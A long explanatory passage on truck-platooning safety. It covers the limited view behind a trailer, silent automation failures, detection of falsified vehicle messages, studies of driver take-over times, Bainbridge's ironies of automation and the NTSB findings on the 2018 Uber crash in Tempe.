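The trailer that provides the looming cue also blocks the view past it. A trailer 2.5 m wide and 10 m ahead hides a strip about 25 m wide at a distance of 100 m, which is enough to cover all the lanes of most motorways in one direction. At a gap of 33 m, the hidden strip is still about 7.5 m wide, or two lanes. (These figures treat the driver's eyes as level with the front bumper. They are actually a little further back, so the trailer hides slightly less.)

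Wang and colleagues distinguish hazards that a driver can see developing from hidden ones that the driver must anticipate from clues, such as a parked van that might conceal a pedestrian. For a following driver in a platoon, the leader's trailer hides nearly everything in the lane ahead, including most of the clues. An ordinary driver who sees traffic bunching up half a kilometre away can guess that the vehicle ahead is about to brake, and can check whether the automation is slowing in time. The following driver usually learns about the braking from the leader's brake lights and from the trailer appearing to grow as the gap closes.

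The lead truck's brake lights are an imperfect clue to a fault in the driver's own truck. The leader brakes many times on a normal journey without the driver needing to act, so the driver also has to notice that their own truck is not slowing down. If the fault makes their truck speed up instead, no brake lights come on at all.

### Silent failures in a simulated platoon

An alarm should help a driver who can see so little. *Modeling Driver Behavior during Automated Vehicle Platooning Failures* (McDonald, Sarkar and colleagues, 2021) tested how much it helps. The study, done for Safe-D, a U.S. university centre for transport safety, put 64 people aged 19 to 65 in a driving simulator. None of them had driven an automated vehicle. The simulated car ran at Level 2 in a line of three vehicles, at 65 mph with a headway of 1 s, or about 29 m.

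After five miles, the lead vehicle either braked or changed lanes and revealed a stalled car. Each person experienced a mild and a severe version of both events, on separate drives. The lead vehicle braked at 2 m/s² in the mild version and 5 m/s² in the severe one, and the stalled car was 10 s and 5 s away, respectively. Half the people got a sound and a visual message announcing the event, and the other half got no signal.

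Eleven of the 256 drives ended in a crash, eight of them with the stalled car. In the remaining drives, the researchers found no statistically significant difference between the alerted and silent groups in take-over time or in how close people came to a collision. Median take-over times were still longer without the alarm in every condition, and the difference was largest in the mild versions. The severity of the event had a much clearer effect than the alarm.

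This result doesn't show that silent failures are harmless. The researchers had told participants to keep their hands on the wheel and stay focused on the drive, and they call the result a "best case scenario" for silent failures. They also left the 11 crashes out of the analysis, which removed the worst responses from the comparison. Other experiments found clearer harm. In one by Louw and colleagues, cited by Wang and colleagues, people doing another task responded more slowly to a silent lane-keeping failure and left their lane more often. In another, by Bianchi Piccinini and colleagues, drivers braked later after a silent failure than when driving manually.

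The Safe-D team then asked what kind of model best reproduced the moment when people braked. Their preferred model adds up evidence $A$ over time:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = k\,\varepsilon(t) - M + \nu(t).$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the difference between the looming the driver sees and the looming the driver expects, $k$ is the weight given to that difference, $M$ is a constant and $\nu$ is random noise. The driver brakes when $A$ reaches 1. The alternative model was a lognormal distribution, a lopsided bell curve that describes how reaction times vary from person to person.

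The looming model came closer to the data. Its Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of mismatch that is zero for a perfect fit, was 0.06, compared with 0.15 for the lognormal curve. This is probably because the looming model takes account of how fast the vehicles are closing. The harder the leader brakes, the faster evidence builds up and the earlier the simulated driver reacts. For a car 1.8 m wide and 29 m ahead, looming passes 0.003 rad/s after about 0.3 s if the leader brakes at 5 m/s², but after 0.7 s at 2 m/s². A curve of reaction times doesn't change with how hard the leader brakes, and a single fixed reaction time would do worse because it also ignores differences between people. Some of the looming model's advantage may come from its flexibility, since McDonald and colleagues tuned three numbers in it to the reaction times from their own experiment.

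The expectation term could matter a great deal in a platoon. A driver who has repeatedly watched the gap shrink and recover has learned to expect some looming. If a real fault began with the same looming, $A$ would then build up more slowly. The experiment included only five miles of driving before each event, which was too short to test this.

### Checking messages by machine

Computers can examine the messages the driver never sees. The CAR 2 CAR Communication Consortium's *Misbehaviour Detection and Reporting to Misbehaviour Authority* (2021), from an industry group of vehicle makers and suppliers, lists the usual checks. Some test a single message for whether the reported speed is possible and whether the reported position is on a road and within radio range. Others compare successive messages. A truck at 80 km/h moves 2.2 m in a tenth of a second, so if its next message after that interval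 puts it 8 m further on, either the position or the speed is wrong. The receiver can also predict the sender's next position and compare it with the message, or check whether two vehicles report being in the same spot.

A vehicle's own radar provides a more independent test. If the truck ahead reports a steady speed while radar shows the gap closing at 2 m/s, either the report or the radar may be wrong. But Nowakowski and colleagues point out that a mismatch alone doesn't prove misbehaviour, because it also arises when a car cuts in or when satellite positioning puts the leader in the wrong lane. Forward radar also checks the truck directly ahead much better than a lead truck that it blocks from view, although the followers may be using the lead truck's messages too.

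Simple checks often miss false data that changes gradually. If a truck raises its reported speed by 0.02 m/s in each message, that looks like a gentle acceleration of 0.2 m/s², and every pair of messages passes. Detecting this requires looking for patterns over a longer period and across several measurements, which machine learning can do. In the tests that the CAR 2 CAR Communication Consortium describes, some learned detectors did slightly better than fixed rules but took about 800 times as long to compute, and they needed large amounts of training data. The consortium leaned toward well-tuned rules for early use, and said that field tests had not yet produced enough results to judge.

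Li and colleagues built AttentionGuard, a learned detector designed for platoons. It uses a transformer, the neural network behind modern language models, to examine the last second of each vehicle's motion. The researchers trained and tested it on simulated platoons of six or seven vehicles travelling at 50 to 150 km/h. The attackers falsified position, speed or acceleration, either by a constant amount or gradually. Sometimes they changed all three together so that the false values still obeyed the laws of physics. Some attacks took place while a vehicle was joining or leaving the platoon.

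The headline result is an F1 score of up to 0.95. F1 combines two measures. Precision is the share of alarms that are real, and recall is the share of real attacks that trigger an alarm, counted here in time steps. With precision $P$ and recall $R$,

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

The score is high only if precision and recall are both high. A detector that raised the alarm at every step would have perfect recall, but its precision would be poor unless attacks were very common.

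The detector's score of 0.95 came from one vehicle's own model making a decision every second. The detector can also make a decision every 100 ms, but at that speed the best vehicle-specific models scored 0.92 and the general model, trained on the whole platoon, scored 0.89. When the general model had data from only one vehicle, its score fell as low as 0.82.

These scores are also averages over attack steps and normal steps, weighted by the number of each, and normal steps made up nearly four fifths of the data. Li and colleagues report enough counts to calculate the two scores separately for the general model with a decision every half second. F1 was about 0.92 for normal steps but only 0.78 for attack steps. Recall on the attack steps was 93%, but precision was 67%, so a third of the alarms were false.

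### What the errors mean for a driver

By the same counts, the detector flagged 13% of normal steps as attacks. At two decisions a second, that would be about 930 false flags an hour for each truck, or one every four seconds. The rate on a real road might be much lower, because many of the false flags in the simulation may have occurred close to attacks. But attacks would also be far rarer there. If one step in 10,000 were an attack and the error rates stayed the same, only about one alarm in 1,400 would be real.

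No driver could act on alarms like that. Braking every time would eliminate most of the benefit of platooning and disturb the trucks behind, while a driver who learned to ignore false alarms would also ignore real ones. Requiring three flags in a row would cut the false alarms to about 16 an hour if the errors were independent, but successive decisions share half their data, so the true improvement would be smaller. Waiting for the second and third flags would also add a second, which is more than twice the 0.45 s that a driver has at a 10 m gap when the leader brakes hard.

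Misses are harder to judge from these scores. Missing one half-second step does little harm if the detector flags the next one, but if it misses a whole attack, the driver's only warning is the sight of the approaching trailer. A driver who trusts the detector may also take the lack of an alarm as a sign that all is well. F1 is calculated over individual steps, so it does not show how many attacks the detector missed entirely or how long it took to raise the first correct alarm.

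Even a perfect detector that raised the alarm within 100 ms would leave the driver only 0.35 s to respond in that emergency, and brake lag would shorten that further. Li and colleagues prefer fast decisions to precise ones when the detector is coupled with an adequate response, but the vehicle would have to make a response that quick. An early alarm helps a driver more while the vehicle ahead is still cruising, provided such alarms are rare enough for the driver to believe them.

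## How long do people take to regain control?

A driver who has heard an alarm or seen the trailer ahead still has to take over. They may need to put down a phone, reach the controls and work out what is happening on the road before acting. In most experiments, people first use the controls within a few seconds, but some take far longer, and a driver who has started using the controls may not yet have the vehicle under control.

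### From the request to a stable vehicle

In *Taking Back the Wheel*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Twente, Zhang (2021) describes a take-over as a series of steps. The driver has to perceive the request, look up at the road, free their hands, and move their hands to the wheel and a foot to the pedals. They also have to understand the situation and choose what to do. After first steering or braking, they still need to steady the vehicle's speed, keep it in its lane and maintain a safe distance from the vehicle ahead.

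Researchers can time some of these steps directly. Eye trackers show when a driver looks up, cameras show when the hands start to move, and the vehicle records the first use of the controls. Many studies count the take-over as complete when the driver has turned the steering wheel by 2 degrees or pressed the brake pedal a tenth of the way down. No instrument shows when the driver has understood the scene. Understanding may come while the hands are moving, or only after the driver starts to steer. In an emergency, the driver may reach for the wheel by reflex before deciding anything.

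Drivers can touch the controls well before they can drive safely. Lu and colleagues (2017), cited by Zhang, showed people video clips of traffic and found that they could need up to 20 s to understand the situation. Merat and colleagues (2014) found that drivers took around 35 to 40 s to stabilise the vehicle after taking over. Drivers can still take some useful action during that time. Braking behind a slowing trailer takes much less understanding than changing lanes in traffic, and it is usually what a following driver in a platoon needs to do first.

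### What 129 studies found

Zhang and her co-authors combined 129 take-over studies, nearly all done in driving simulators, with 4,556 participants in total. The studies supplied 520 average take-over times for different groups and conditions, ranging from 0.69 s to 19.79 s, with an overall mean of 2.72 s. The range is wide mostly because participants had to do different things in different experiments. In one of the fastest, drivers only had to brake when they saw a red stop sign, and they took 0.87 s on average. In the slowest, they had a 60 s countdown and no reason to hurry.

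To find out what makes people faster or slower, the researchers looked at studies that compared two conditions within the same experiment. The table gives the average difference in take-over time.

| Comparison | Difference in mean take-over time |
|---|---|
| Long time budget instead of a short one | 1.35 s slower |
| Holding a device | 1.33 s slower |
| Eyes closed instead of alert with no other task* | 1.19 s slower |
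| Other traffic nearby* | 0.49 s slower |
| Hands-free visual task instead of no task | 0.29 s slower |
| Driver can anticipate the request* | 0.54 s faster |
| A take-over request instead of none | 0.58 s faster |
| Second take-over instead of the first | 1.00 s faster |
| Sound or vibration instead of a purely visual request* | 1.41 s faster |

*Based on five studies or fewer.

Takeover time seems to depend more on what drivers are holding than on what they are looking at. Reading from a mounted screen delayed takeover by about 0.3 s on average, whereas holding a device caused more than four times that delay, because the driver has to put it down before taking the wheel. Age had no clear effect, even though some studies compared people of about 20 with people of about 70. Older people have slower reflexes, but Zhang and her co-authors suggest that they may also be more cautious and take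 over promptly even when there is no rush.

The Safe-D experiment found no such clear gain from an alarm, probably because the drivers were already concentrating on the road with their hands on the wheel.

The researchers also fitted a statistical model to all 520 averages. It predicts the logarithm of the take-over time, so each factor multiplies the time instead of adding a fixed number of seconds. In an urgent situation with an audible request, a driver at Level 3 or above who is doing a hands-free visual task takes 2.15 s on average. Holding a device multiplies that by 1.26, and having to allow for other road users multiplies it by 1.20. A driver who faces both would take

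$$2.15 \times 1.26 \times 1.20 \approx 3.25 \text{ s}.$$

At Level 2, where drivers are already supposed to be watching the road, the model gives 1.62 s instead of the original 2.15 s.

### Truck drivers leaving a platoon

Only three of the 129 studies involved trucks, so Zhang also analysed simulator experiments on platooning at TNO, a Dutch research organisation. In the first, 22 professional truck drivers sat in a real DAF cab on a moving platform and followed another truck at 80 km/h. The simulated system, which did not need supervision, steered and controlled speed at a headway of 0.8 s (about 18 m), as in ENSEMBLE's first design.

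On separate drives, the drivers watched the road, used a handheld tablet or rested with their eyes closed. After four minutes of watching, or eight minutes of either other activity, a sound and a message prompted them to take over. They pressed a button on the steering wheel when they felt ready, with no time limit. Zhang divided the response time into how long drivers took to start moving their hands and how long they then took to press the button.

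| Activity before the request | Until the hands move | From then to the button press | Total | Fastest and slowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watching the road | 0.78 s | 1.67 s | 2.45 s | 1.75 to 3.80 s |
| Using a handheld tablet | 0.91 s | 4.61 s | 5.53 s | 3.62 to 8.54 s |
| Resting with eyes closed | 1.89 s | 3.53 s | 5.42 s | 2.19 to 11.31 s |

Tablet users began to move almost as soon as the drivers who were watching the road, but then lost time putting the tablet away, and two also had to put on or take off their glasses. Drivers with their eyes closed were slower to start moving, and six of them had leaned back to rest and then had to adjust their seats. These six took 5.7 s on average from the first hand movement to the button, compared with 2.0 s for drivers who could reach straight for the wheel.

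A louder alarm would do little to shorten most of these delays. At 80 km/h, a truck travels about 120 m in the 5.5 s that the average tablet user needed, and for over 100 m of that, the driver already knew they had to take over.

TNO repeated the experiment with another group of professional drivers and a tablet mounted on the centre console. The drivers used it for a standard task, spotting an upward arrow in a grid of arrows. Zhang analysed data from 22 of them. They took control about 2.8 s sooner than the drivers who had held a tablet, mainly because their hands were free. Once they started to move, they were about as quick as drivers who had been watching the road. But they took longer to start moving, perhaps because the arrow task absorbed them more than free use of a tablet would.

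A mount alone would probably save less than 2.8 s. The two experiments used different people, tasks and drive lengths, and the studies in the meta-analysis that isolated the effect of holding a device found a difference about half that size.

For comparison, 18 ordinary car drivers followed a vehicle at 100 km/h in the same simulator, now fitted with a BMW body. They took 3.8 s on average to take over, against 4.5 s for the truck drivers in the handheld-tablet experiment. The difference was not statistically significant, so this comparison gives no evidence that professional experience makes a take-over faster. The truck drivers were slower to reach the controls after resting with their eyes closed. They also waited much longer before pressing the accelerator, between 5 and 8 s on average, compared with 1.0 to 1.4 s for the car drivers. Waiting was sensible because slowing a little widens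 the gap to the vehicle ahead.

### The slowest drivers

The time a system gives drivers to take over has to cover nearly everyone, including people who are slow on that occasion. If the system allows only the average take-over time, a large share of drivers will be too late.

In the handheld-tablet experiment, response times averaged 4.45 s across all three activities. 95% of responses came within 8.5 s, and the slowest took 11.3 s. In the mounted-tablet experiment, the average was 2.99 s, but the slowest response took 13.27 s. Zhang reports that in both experiments, every response longer than 8.6 s came from a driver who had been resting with closed eyes and appeared to have fallen asleep. One of these drivers seemed confused for the first few seconds after waking.

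Drivers who are awake can also be slow to respond. Claims Journal (2017) described a simulator study by Eriksson and Stanton in which 26 people drove at 70 mph, with and without a distracting task. When nothing urgent was happening, they took between 1.9 and 25.7 s to resume control. At 70 mph, a car travels about 800 m in 25.7 s.

Most take-over times bunch at the fast end and a few are very slow. The lognormal curve from the Safe-D study gives a rough idea of how long the slow ones are. If the mean is $m$ and the standard deviation is $s$, the time within which a share $q$ of drivers respond is

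$$t_q = \frac{m}{\sqrt{1+s^2/m^2}}\; e^{z_q \sigma}, \qquad \sigma = \sqrt{\ln\left(1+\frac{s^2}{m^2}\right)}.$$

Here $z_q$ comes from the standard normal distribution and is 0 for half of the drivers, 1.64 for 95%, 2.33 for 99% and 3.09 for 99.9%. With the handheld-tablet experiment's mean of 4.45 s and standard deviation of 2.21 s, half of the drivers respond within 4.0 s, 95% within 8.6 s, 99% within 11.9 s and 99.9% within about 17 s. The 95% figure is very close to the 8.5 s that Zhang observed. The last two are extrapolations from 53 responses, and sleeping drivers may not follow the fitted curve. According to that curve, a system that allowed only the mean of 4.45 s would give about 40% of drivers too little time.

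Factors that slow the average driver tend to slow the slowest drivers even more. Across the studies in the meta-analysis that reported both the mean take-over time and its standard deviation, the correlation between the two was 0.82, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. A handheld device that adds about a second to the mean is therefore likely to add more than a second to the time a designer has to allow for drivers to take over.

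A platoon makes the problem worse because several drivers may have to take over at once. If three following drivers each have a 95% chance of responding in time, and their responses are independent, the chance that all three respond in time is 86%.

The published averages may also make drivers look faster than they are. Zhang and her co-authors point out that the averages exclude participants who never reacted at all. They do not consider their meta-analysis suitable for setting a safe time budget, because crashes depend on rare, extreme responses that group averages do not show.

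### After the driver says "ready"

The truck drivers decided for themselves when they were ready, so TNO could check whether they were right. On some drives in both experiments, the lead truck braked at 5 m/s² for 2 s soon after the driver pressed the button. In the handheld-tablet experiment, it braked 3 s after the button press, and every driver avoided a collision. On average, they braked 1.07 s after the lead truck's brake lights came on.

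In the mounted-tablet experiment, the lead truck braked as soon as the driver pressed the button. One driver, who had been resting with closed eyes, responded too late and hit it. The average brake response after resting was 1.19 s (standard deviation 0.38 s), not significantly slower than after the other activities. By the earlier reasoning about braking trucks, a driver 18 m behind who can brake at 6 m/s² has a little under 2 s to start braking in this situation. The average response would be fast enough, but one about two standard deviations slower would not.

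One crash in 22 drives after resting is too little data to estimate the risk. The true rate could plausibly be from well under 1% to more than 20%. But the crash shows that a driver can press the button, believe they are ready and still be unable to handle an ordinary braking manoeuvre.

In both experiments, drivers' lane position and speed steadied within 10 to 20 s. The evidence is mixed on whether drivers' earlier activity affected their steering. In the handheld-tablet experiment, drivers who had been using the tablet or had their eyes closed steered less steadily at first. In the mounted-tablet experiment, only the group that had been watching the road weaved noticeably in the first 10 s.

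The gap to the truck ahead took much longer to return to normal. In the handheld-tablet experiment, drivers increased it for about a minute and a half before the headway levelled off at around 2.7 s. In the mounted-tablet experiment, measurements ended two minutes after the take-over, and drivers who had been watching the road or using the tablet were still following more closely than in ordinary manual driving. Those who had been watching the road kept the shortest gaps, perhaps because they had grown used to seeing a trailer so close.

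In the more hopeful case, a radio link fails and an alarm sounds while the lead truck is still cruising. Most drivers would take over within 10 s, which is soon enough if nothing else happens. But for the next minute or so, they would be driving by hand at a gap chosen for a computer. In an earlier German simulator study by Skottke and colleagues (2014), which Zhang cites, car drivers kept shorter headways for about 10 km after leaving an automated platoon.

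### From the simulator to the road

Takeover times measured in simulators could be longer or shorter than real ones, depending on the situation. Drivers may feel little pressure to hurry because nobody gets hurt in a simulated crash. The truck drivers in the TNO experiments also had permission to take as long as they liked. A driver who saw a real trailer closing in would surely take over faster, without stopping to adjust the seat.

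Other features of the experiments made people faster. The drivers practised joining and leaving the platoon beforehand, then repeated it over several drives. They knew a request would come, and it came within eight minutes. According to the meta-analysis, repeating a take-over saves about 1 s and being able to anticipate it saves about 0.5 s. The drivers also took over just by pressing a button, whereas drivers in many other studies had to choose between braking and steering. Zhang mentions both repetition and the button as possible reasons why the truck drivers were quicker than the car drivers in Eriksson and Stanton's study.

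For a sudden fault on a long trip, the studies' use of practice and short drives probably distorts the results more than the lack of real danger does. A driver who notices real danger can react faster, but that can't make up for an hour of boredom before the alarm. Only five of the 129 studies used a real car, and Zhang and her co-authors think simulators are more reliable for identifying which conditions slow people down than for measuring the exact number of seconds.

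There is less evidence from real vehicles, and it does not always match simulator results. Castritius and colleagues (2020) studied professional truck drivers on public roads before and after they drove in a platoon with a headway of 0.6 or 0.9 s. The drivers kept their lane less steadily afterwards, as in some simulator studies, but their following distance did not change significantly. The researchers cautioned that surrounding traffic may have influenced the following-distance result, since drivers on a public road cannot choose their gap freely.

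It is also unclear how longer automated drives affect drivers' responses. Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues note in *Automation Aftereffects* that drivers in simulators have responded later and swerved or braked more aggressively after automated driving, and that longer periods of automation seem to make this worse. To see whether the same happens in a real vehicle, they took 17 drivers to a test track. Each driver met the same roadworks four times, twice while driving manually, once after a short automated stretch and once after a long one. This design separates the effect of automation from the difficulty of the roadworks. But a study of 17 people can only describe typical drivers, and would probably miss a response that occurs once in a hundred take-overs.

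Some newer work examines the conditions around the take-over. Nord University and the Politecnico di Torino presented a study of 80 drivers in Norway and Italy at the 2025 ICTCT conference in Berlin, on how motorway ramp design and traffic volume affect take-overs from Level 3 automation. *When there is no rush to take over* concerns planned motorway exits, where the vehicle can issue its request in several stages and let drivers regain awareness of the road at their own pace. *Regaining situational awareness as a user in charge*, published by the British government, covers people who have no duty to watch the road until the vehicle asks them to take over.

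These studies address a weakness of the older ones, which often measured only the time until the driver first touched the controls. But a request can be made in stages only if the need for the driver can be predicted well in advance. This is possible when a platoon approaches its exit, so its drivers could have a minute or more to prepare, whereas a radio failure or a false message comes without such notice.

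### Do people respond faster in an emergency?

Most of the truck drivers' times come from unhurried take-overs, and the meta-analysis confirms that people are quicker in an emergency. In its model, the typical driver's average take-over time falls from 3.43 s at low urgency to 2.75 s at medium urgency and 2.15 s at high urgency, a reduction of up to 37%. High urgency generally means a collision is no more than 8 s away.

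An earlier review of 25 studies by Eriksson and Stanton, which Zhang summarises, gives averages for particular time budgets:

| Time budget | Average take-over time | Time left over |
|---|---|---|
| 7 s | 3.04 s | 3.96 s |
| 6 s | 2.69 s | 3.31 s |
| 4 s | 2.05 s | 1.95 s |
| 3 s | 1.14 s | 1.86 s |

Drivers given 3 s to take over responded 1.9 s sooner on average than drivers given 7 s, which made up for a little under half of the 4 s they lost. Papadimitriou and colleagues used the shortest and longest of these average response times as the limits in their motorway simulation, so it included no driver slower than the longest average.

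Part of the apparent speed-up comes from how researchers collect the data. If a collision is 3 s away, nobody can record a take-over time of 4 s. A driver who would have needed that long crashes, and may not be counted in the average.

Drivers who have to take over quickly may also drive less safely. Gold and colleagues (2013), also cited by Zhang, found that drivers who had 7 s to avoid an obstacle checked their mirrors less and made riskier manoeuvres than people who had been driving manually all along. Other studies found more crashes, more abrupt steering and braking, and poorer awareness of hazards when drivers had less time. In a platoon, abrupt braking can also create an emergency for the truck behind. Many researchers regard 7 to 10 s as enough for a distracted driver to avoid a crash, but Gold and colleagues' result suggests that 7 s is too short for a careful response.

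Attentive drivers can respond well in a sudden emergency. In a separate trial in the TNO simulator, the system failed without warning and a stationary truck appeared ahead. All the truck drivers avoided it, but they had been watching the road and had no tablet or permission to rest.

In the closest test of the 10 m gap, which Zhang describes, drivers in the Japanese truck-platooning project Energy ITS followed another truck at 80 km/h with a headway of 0.45 s. They were told to brake hard as soon as its brake lights came on. They knew an emergency was coming and had nothing else to do. Their average response time was around 0.6 s, shorter than any of the 520 averages in the meta-analysis but still longer than the headway, so they could avoid a collision only if their own truck braked harder than the one in front.

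If both trucks brake at 6 m/s² and the driver needs 0.6 s to respond, the follower hits the leader at 3.6 m/s, or about 13 km/h. To avoid the collision, the follower would have to brake at about 6.5 m/s². A driver who had spent an hour behind the same trailer, with no reason to expect trouble, would probably respond more slowly than these drivers did.

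## Why do supervisors stop paying attention, and what helps?

An hour behind the same trailer slows a driver's reactions, and automation can also weaken the driver's skills. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, argued that automation can make a human's remaining work harder while taking away the practice and knowledge that the work requires. She was writing about industrial plants and aircraft, but most of her argument also applies to a driver in a platoon.

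### Bainbridge's argument

She begins by noting that designers often regard the human operator as unreliable, so they automate as much as they can and leave the operator the tasks they could not work out how to automate. In a platoon, for example, a computer can hold a 10 m gap all day, but the driver has to deal with a lost radio link, a false message or debris on the road.

The operator is also badly prepared for these cases because manual skill fades without use. Experienced plant operators can move a process to a new setting with a few well-timed actions, whereas beginners overshoot and have to correct. Bainbridge points out that an expert who has only been monitoring may perform like a beginner again. A truck driver in that position might brake too hard and then too little, and the trucks behind would have to adjust each time.

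The operator also lacks up-to-date knowledge of the situation. People in manual control constantly predict what will happen next, and those predictions take time to build up. According to Bainbridge, operators of manually controlled plants may arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator who must take over immediately can act only on minimal information. A take-over usually means that something has gone wrong, so an operator with reduced skill has to handle a situation that demands more skill than usual.

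Monitoring automation is difficult, as taking over from it is, because companies install automation that does the job better than a person, then ask a person to check it. If a computer decides faster than a human and uses more data, the human can't check each decision as it happens and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. For example, a following driver can't recalculate a braking command based on ten radio messages a second, and can only see whether the gap looks right.

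Even the gap can be misleading, because automatic control can hide a failure by compensating for it. If a truck's brakes are overheating, the controller presses them harder to get the same deceleration. The gap stays at 10 m, and the driver sees nothing wrong until pressing harder no longer works. Bainbridge therefore wanted automatic systems to fail obviously.

Some of Bainbridge's premises fit truck drivers better than others. Loss of manual skill matters less as long as drivers still handle towns, ramps and depots themselves. It could matter more for a later generation that learns the job with the automation switched on. Bainbridge had a similar worry about the automated plants of her day, which relied on skills people had learned in manual plants. Lack of knowledge about the current situation, however, affects drivers from the first minutes of an automated trip. Baxter, Rooksby and colleagues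 (2012) returned to her argument almost three decades later in *The ironies of automation... still going strong at 30?*, using case studies from three fields to identify where the ironies persist.

### Boredom and trust

Attention also fades during monitoring. In the 1940s, the psychologist Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a pointer move around a blank clock face for two hours and report the rare jumps that were twice as long as usual. They missed more of these after the first half hour. Bainbridge cites his work as evidence that even a highly motivated person cannot watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour if very little happens on it. She concludes that an automatic alarm has to do the monitoring, which raises the question of who will notice when the alarm fails. Requiring operators to fill in a log doesn't ensure that they pay attention, because people can write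 down numbers without noticing what they are.

Drivers in a platoon may start looking elsewhere much sooner. In a simulator experiment at TNO that Zhang analysed, ten truck drivers followed a truck for about five minutes at a headway of 0.3 s. They had no other task and had been told to pay attention to the traffic. They spent 62% of the time looking through the windscreen, compared with 85% when driving manually. Video recordings showed them mostly looking out of the left-hand window instead.

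Drivers relieved of the dull but demanding task of watching may doze off. Hjälmdahl, Krupenia and Thorslund (2017) compared partial and full automation in a truck-platooning simulator. According to Hager and colleagues' summary of the study, partial automation increased the work of supervising, while higher automation made drivers less alert and sleepier. Some resting drivers in the TNO experiments also appeared to doze off.

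Overtrust, or relying on a system more than its reliability justifies, is a separate cause of inattention. A bored driver may stop watching despite knowing that it matters, whereas an overtrusting driver sees no need to watch. Personal experience does little to correct overtrust because serious failures are rare. If a system fails once every 500 hours on average, about one driver in seven will go 1,000 hours, or around six months of full-time driving, without seeing a failure. From that experience alone, the driver couldn't tell whether the system fails once every 500 hours or once every 50,000.

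This is how a more reliable system can have a worse human fallback. If the automation fails $\lambda$ times an hour and the driver catches a share $p$ of the failures, the rate of failures that nobody catches is

$$r = \lambda(1-p).$$

Suppose an early version of an automated vehicle fails once every 100 hours, and alert drivers catch 95% of the failures. One failure then goes uncaught every 2,000 hours. Engineers later make the automation ten times as reliable, so it fails once every 1,000 hours. If drivers relax and catch only half of the failures, one still goes uncaught every 2,000 hours. If they catch only 20%, one goes uncaught every 1,250 hours, which is worse than before.

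These numbers are invented, and a smaller loss of attention would leave the improved system safer overall. The more likely mistake is to assume that drivers will keep catching 95% of failures. A designer who assumed this would expect one uncaught failure every 20,000 hours, but the true rate in the first case would be ten times as high.

### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's accident report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the car was a modified Volvo that had been driving itself for about 19 minutes. One operator sat in the driver's seat. Uber's rules required her to watch the road and the system, and to keep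 her hands hovering above the wheel and a foot above the brake. She was streaming a television show on her phone, which she had put at the bottom of the centre console.

The table covers the last six seconds. Most of its data comes from the NTSB, but the system's actions at 1.5 s and 0.2 s come from *Blind Spot*, an article on the DeepLearning.AI website.

| Time before impact | Automated system | Operator |
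|---|---|---|
| About 6 s | Drives at about 44 mph | Looks down |
| 5.6 s | Radar detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.2 s | Lidar, a laser sensor, detects an unknown object, which the system treats as stationary | Still looking down |
| 4.2 to 2.7 s | Classification switches between vehicle and unknown object | Still looking down |
| 2.6 s | Classifies her as a bicycle, again stationary | Still looking down |
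| 1.5 s | Plans to steer around her | Still looking down |
| 1.2 s | Determines that a collision is imminent but holds back from braking | Still looking down |
| About 1 s | Still holding back | Looks up |
| 0.2 s | Sounds an alert and announces a gradual slowdown | Looking ahead |
| 0.02 s | Slowing gently | Starts to steer left |
| 0 s | Hits Herzberg at 39 mph | |

The sensors detected Herzberg early enough, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time it changed its classification, it discarded its record of her earlier movement. It then treated her as stationary or, when it classified her as a vehicle, predicted that she would travel along the next lane. Until the last moments, it did not predict that she would be in the car's path.

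By then, Uber's design was delaying the braking. If avoiding a collision required very hard or sudden braking, the system waited one second while it checked the hazard, unless the operator took over sooner. Uber added the delay because it worried that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. The operator got no alert when the delay began, although Uber relied on her to deal with the emergency. If the collision was still unavoidable after the wait, the system sounded an alert and slowed the car gently instead of braking hard to reduce the impact.

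The system capped its deceleration at 7 m/s² and limited how fast it could build up to 5 m/s² each second. If it had started to brake within those limits 1.2 s before impact, the car would have slowed by roughly ½ × 5 × 1.2² = 3.6 m/s, or 8 mph. That wouldn't have prevented the collision but might have made it less severe.

Uber had also disabled Volvo's own collision warning and automatic emergency braking whenever Uber's system was driving. According to Streetsblog USA, Uber explained that Volvo's braking was designed for a human driver and was incompatible with its own system at the time. The NTSB concluded that Uber had removed a layer of protection without fully replacing it.

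The operator probably had enough time to respond, unlike a driver 10 m behind a braking truck. The NTSB found that she could likely have avoided the crash or reduced the impact if she had been attentive. A rough calculation supports this. Police determined that the car could brake at an average of 0.92 g there, so it could stop from 45 mph in about 22 m. A response time of 1.5 s would add 30 m. To stop within those 52 m, the operator would have had to notice Herzberg a little under 3 s before impact, but she looked up only about 1 s before it.

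Uber had made that failure more likely. Less than five months earlier, it had cut its crews from two operators to one, while other companies, such as Cruise, used two (Fortune, 2019). The NTSB said that this increased the demands on the remaining operator and removed a safeguard. A camera faced her, but Uber rarely reviewed the recordings to check whether operators were following the rules. Its self-driving unit in Tempe had no separate safety division or formal safety plan. According to Streetsblog USA, Uber acknowledged that it had underestimated how difficult the job would be for its drivers.

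The investigators ruled out fatigue, intoxication and lack of experience as factors in the operator's behaviour. They called her long distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, their term for the loss of attention that comes with a system that usually works. They found that the probable cause of the crash was her failure to monitor the road and the system. They listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors, along with Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

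Only the operator faced criminal charges. Prosecutors concluded in 2019 that they had no basis for charging Uber. In 2020, a grand jury indicted the operator for negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment in 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

After the crash, Uber put a second operator back in its cars, monitored operators' attention in real time and left Volvo's emergency braking switched on. It also let its own system brake hard to reduce an impact. Fortune reports that, by Uber's own estimate, the revised software would have recognised Herzberg and started to brake more than 4 s before the original impact. If that is right, an attentive human would not have been necessary in this case.

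### A display that shows the platoon's status

Telling drivers in a platoon more about what the automation is doing might help them stay attentive. Hager and colleagues at Johannes Kepler University in Linz tested a simple display that showed whether the vehicle was connected to the platoon and how many metres it was from the leader.

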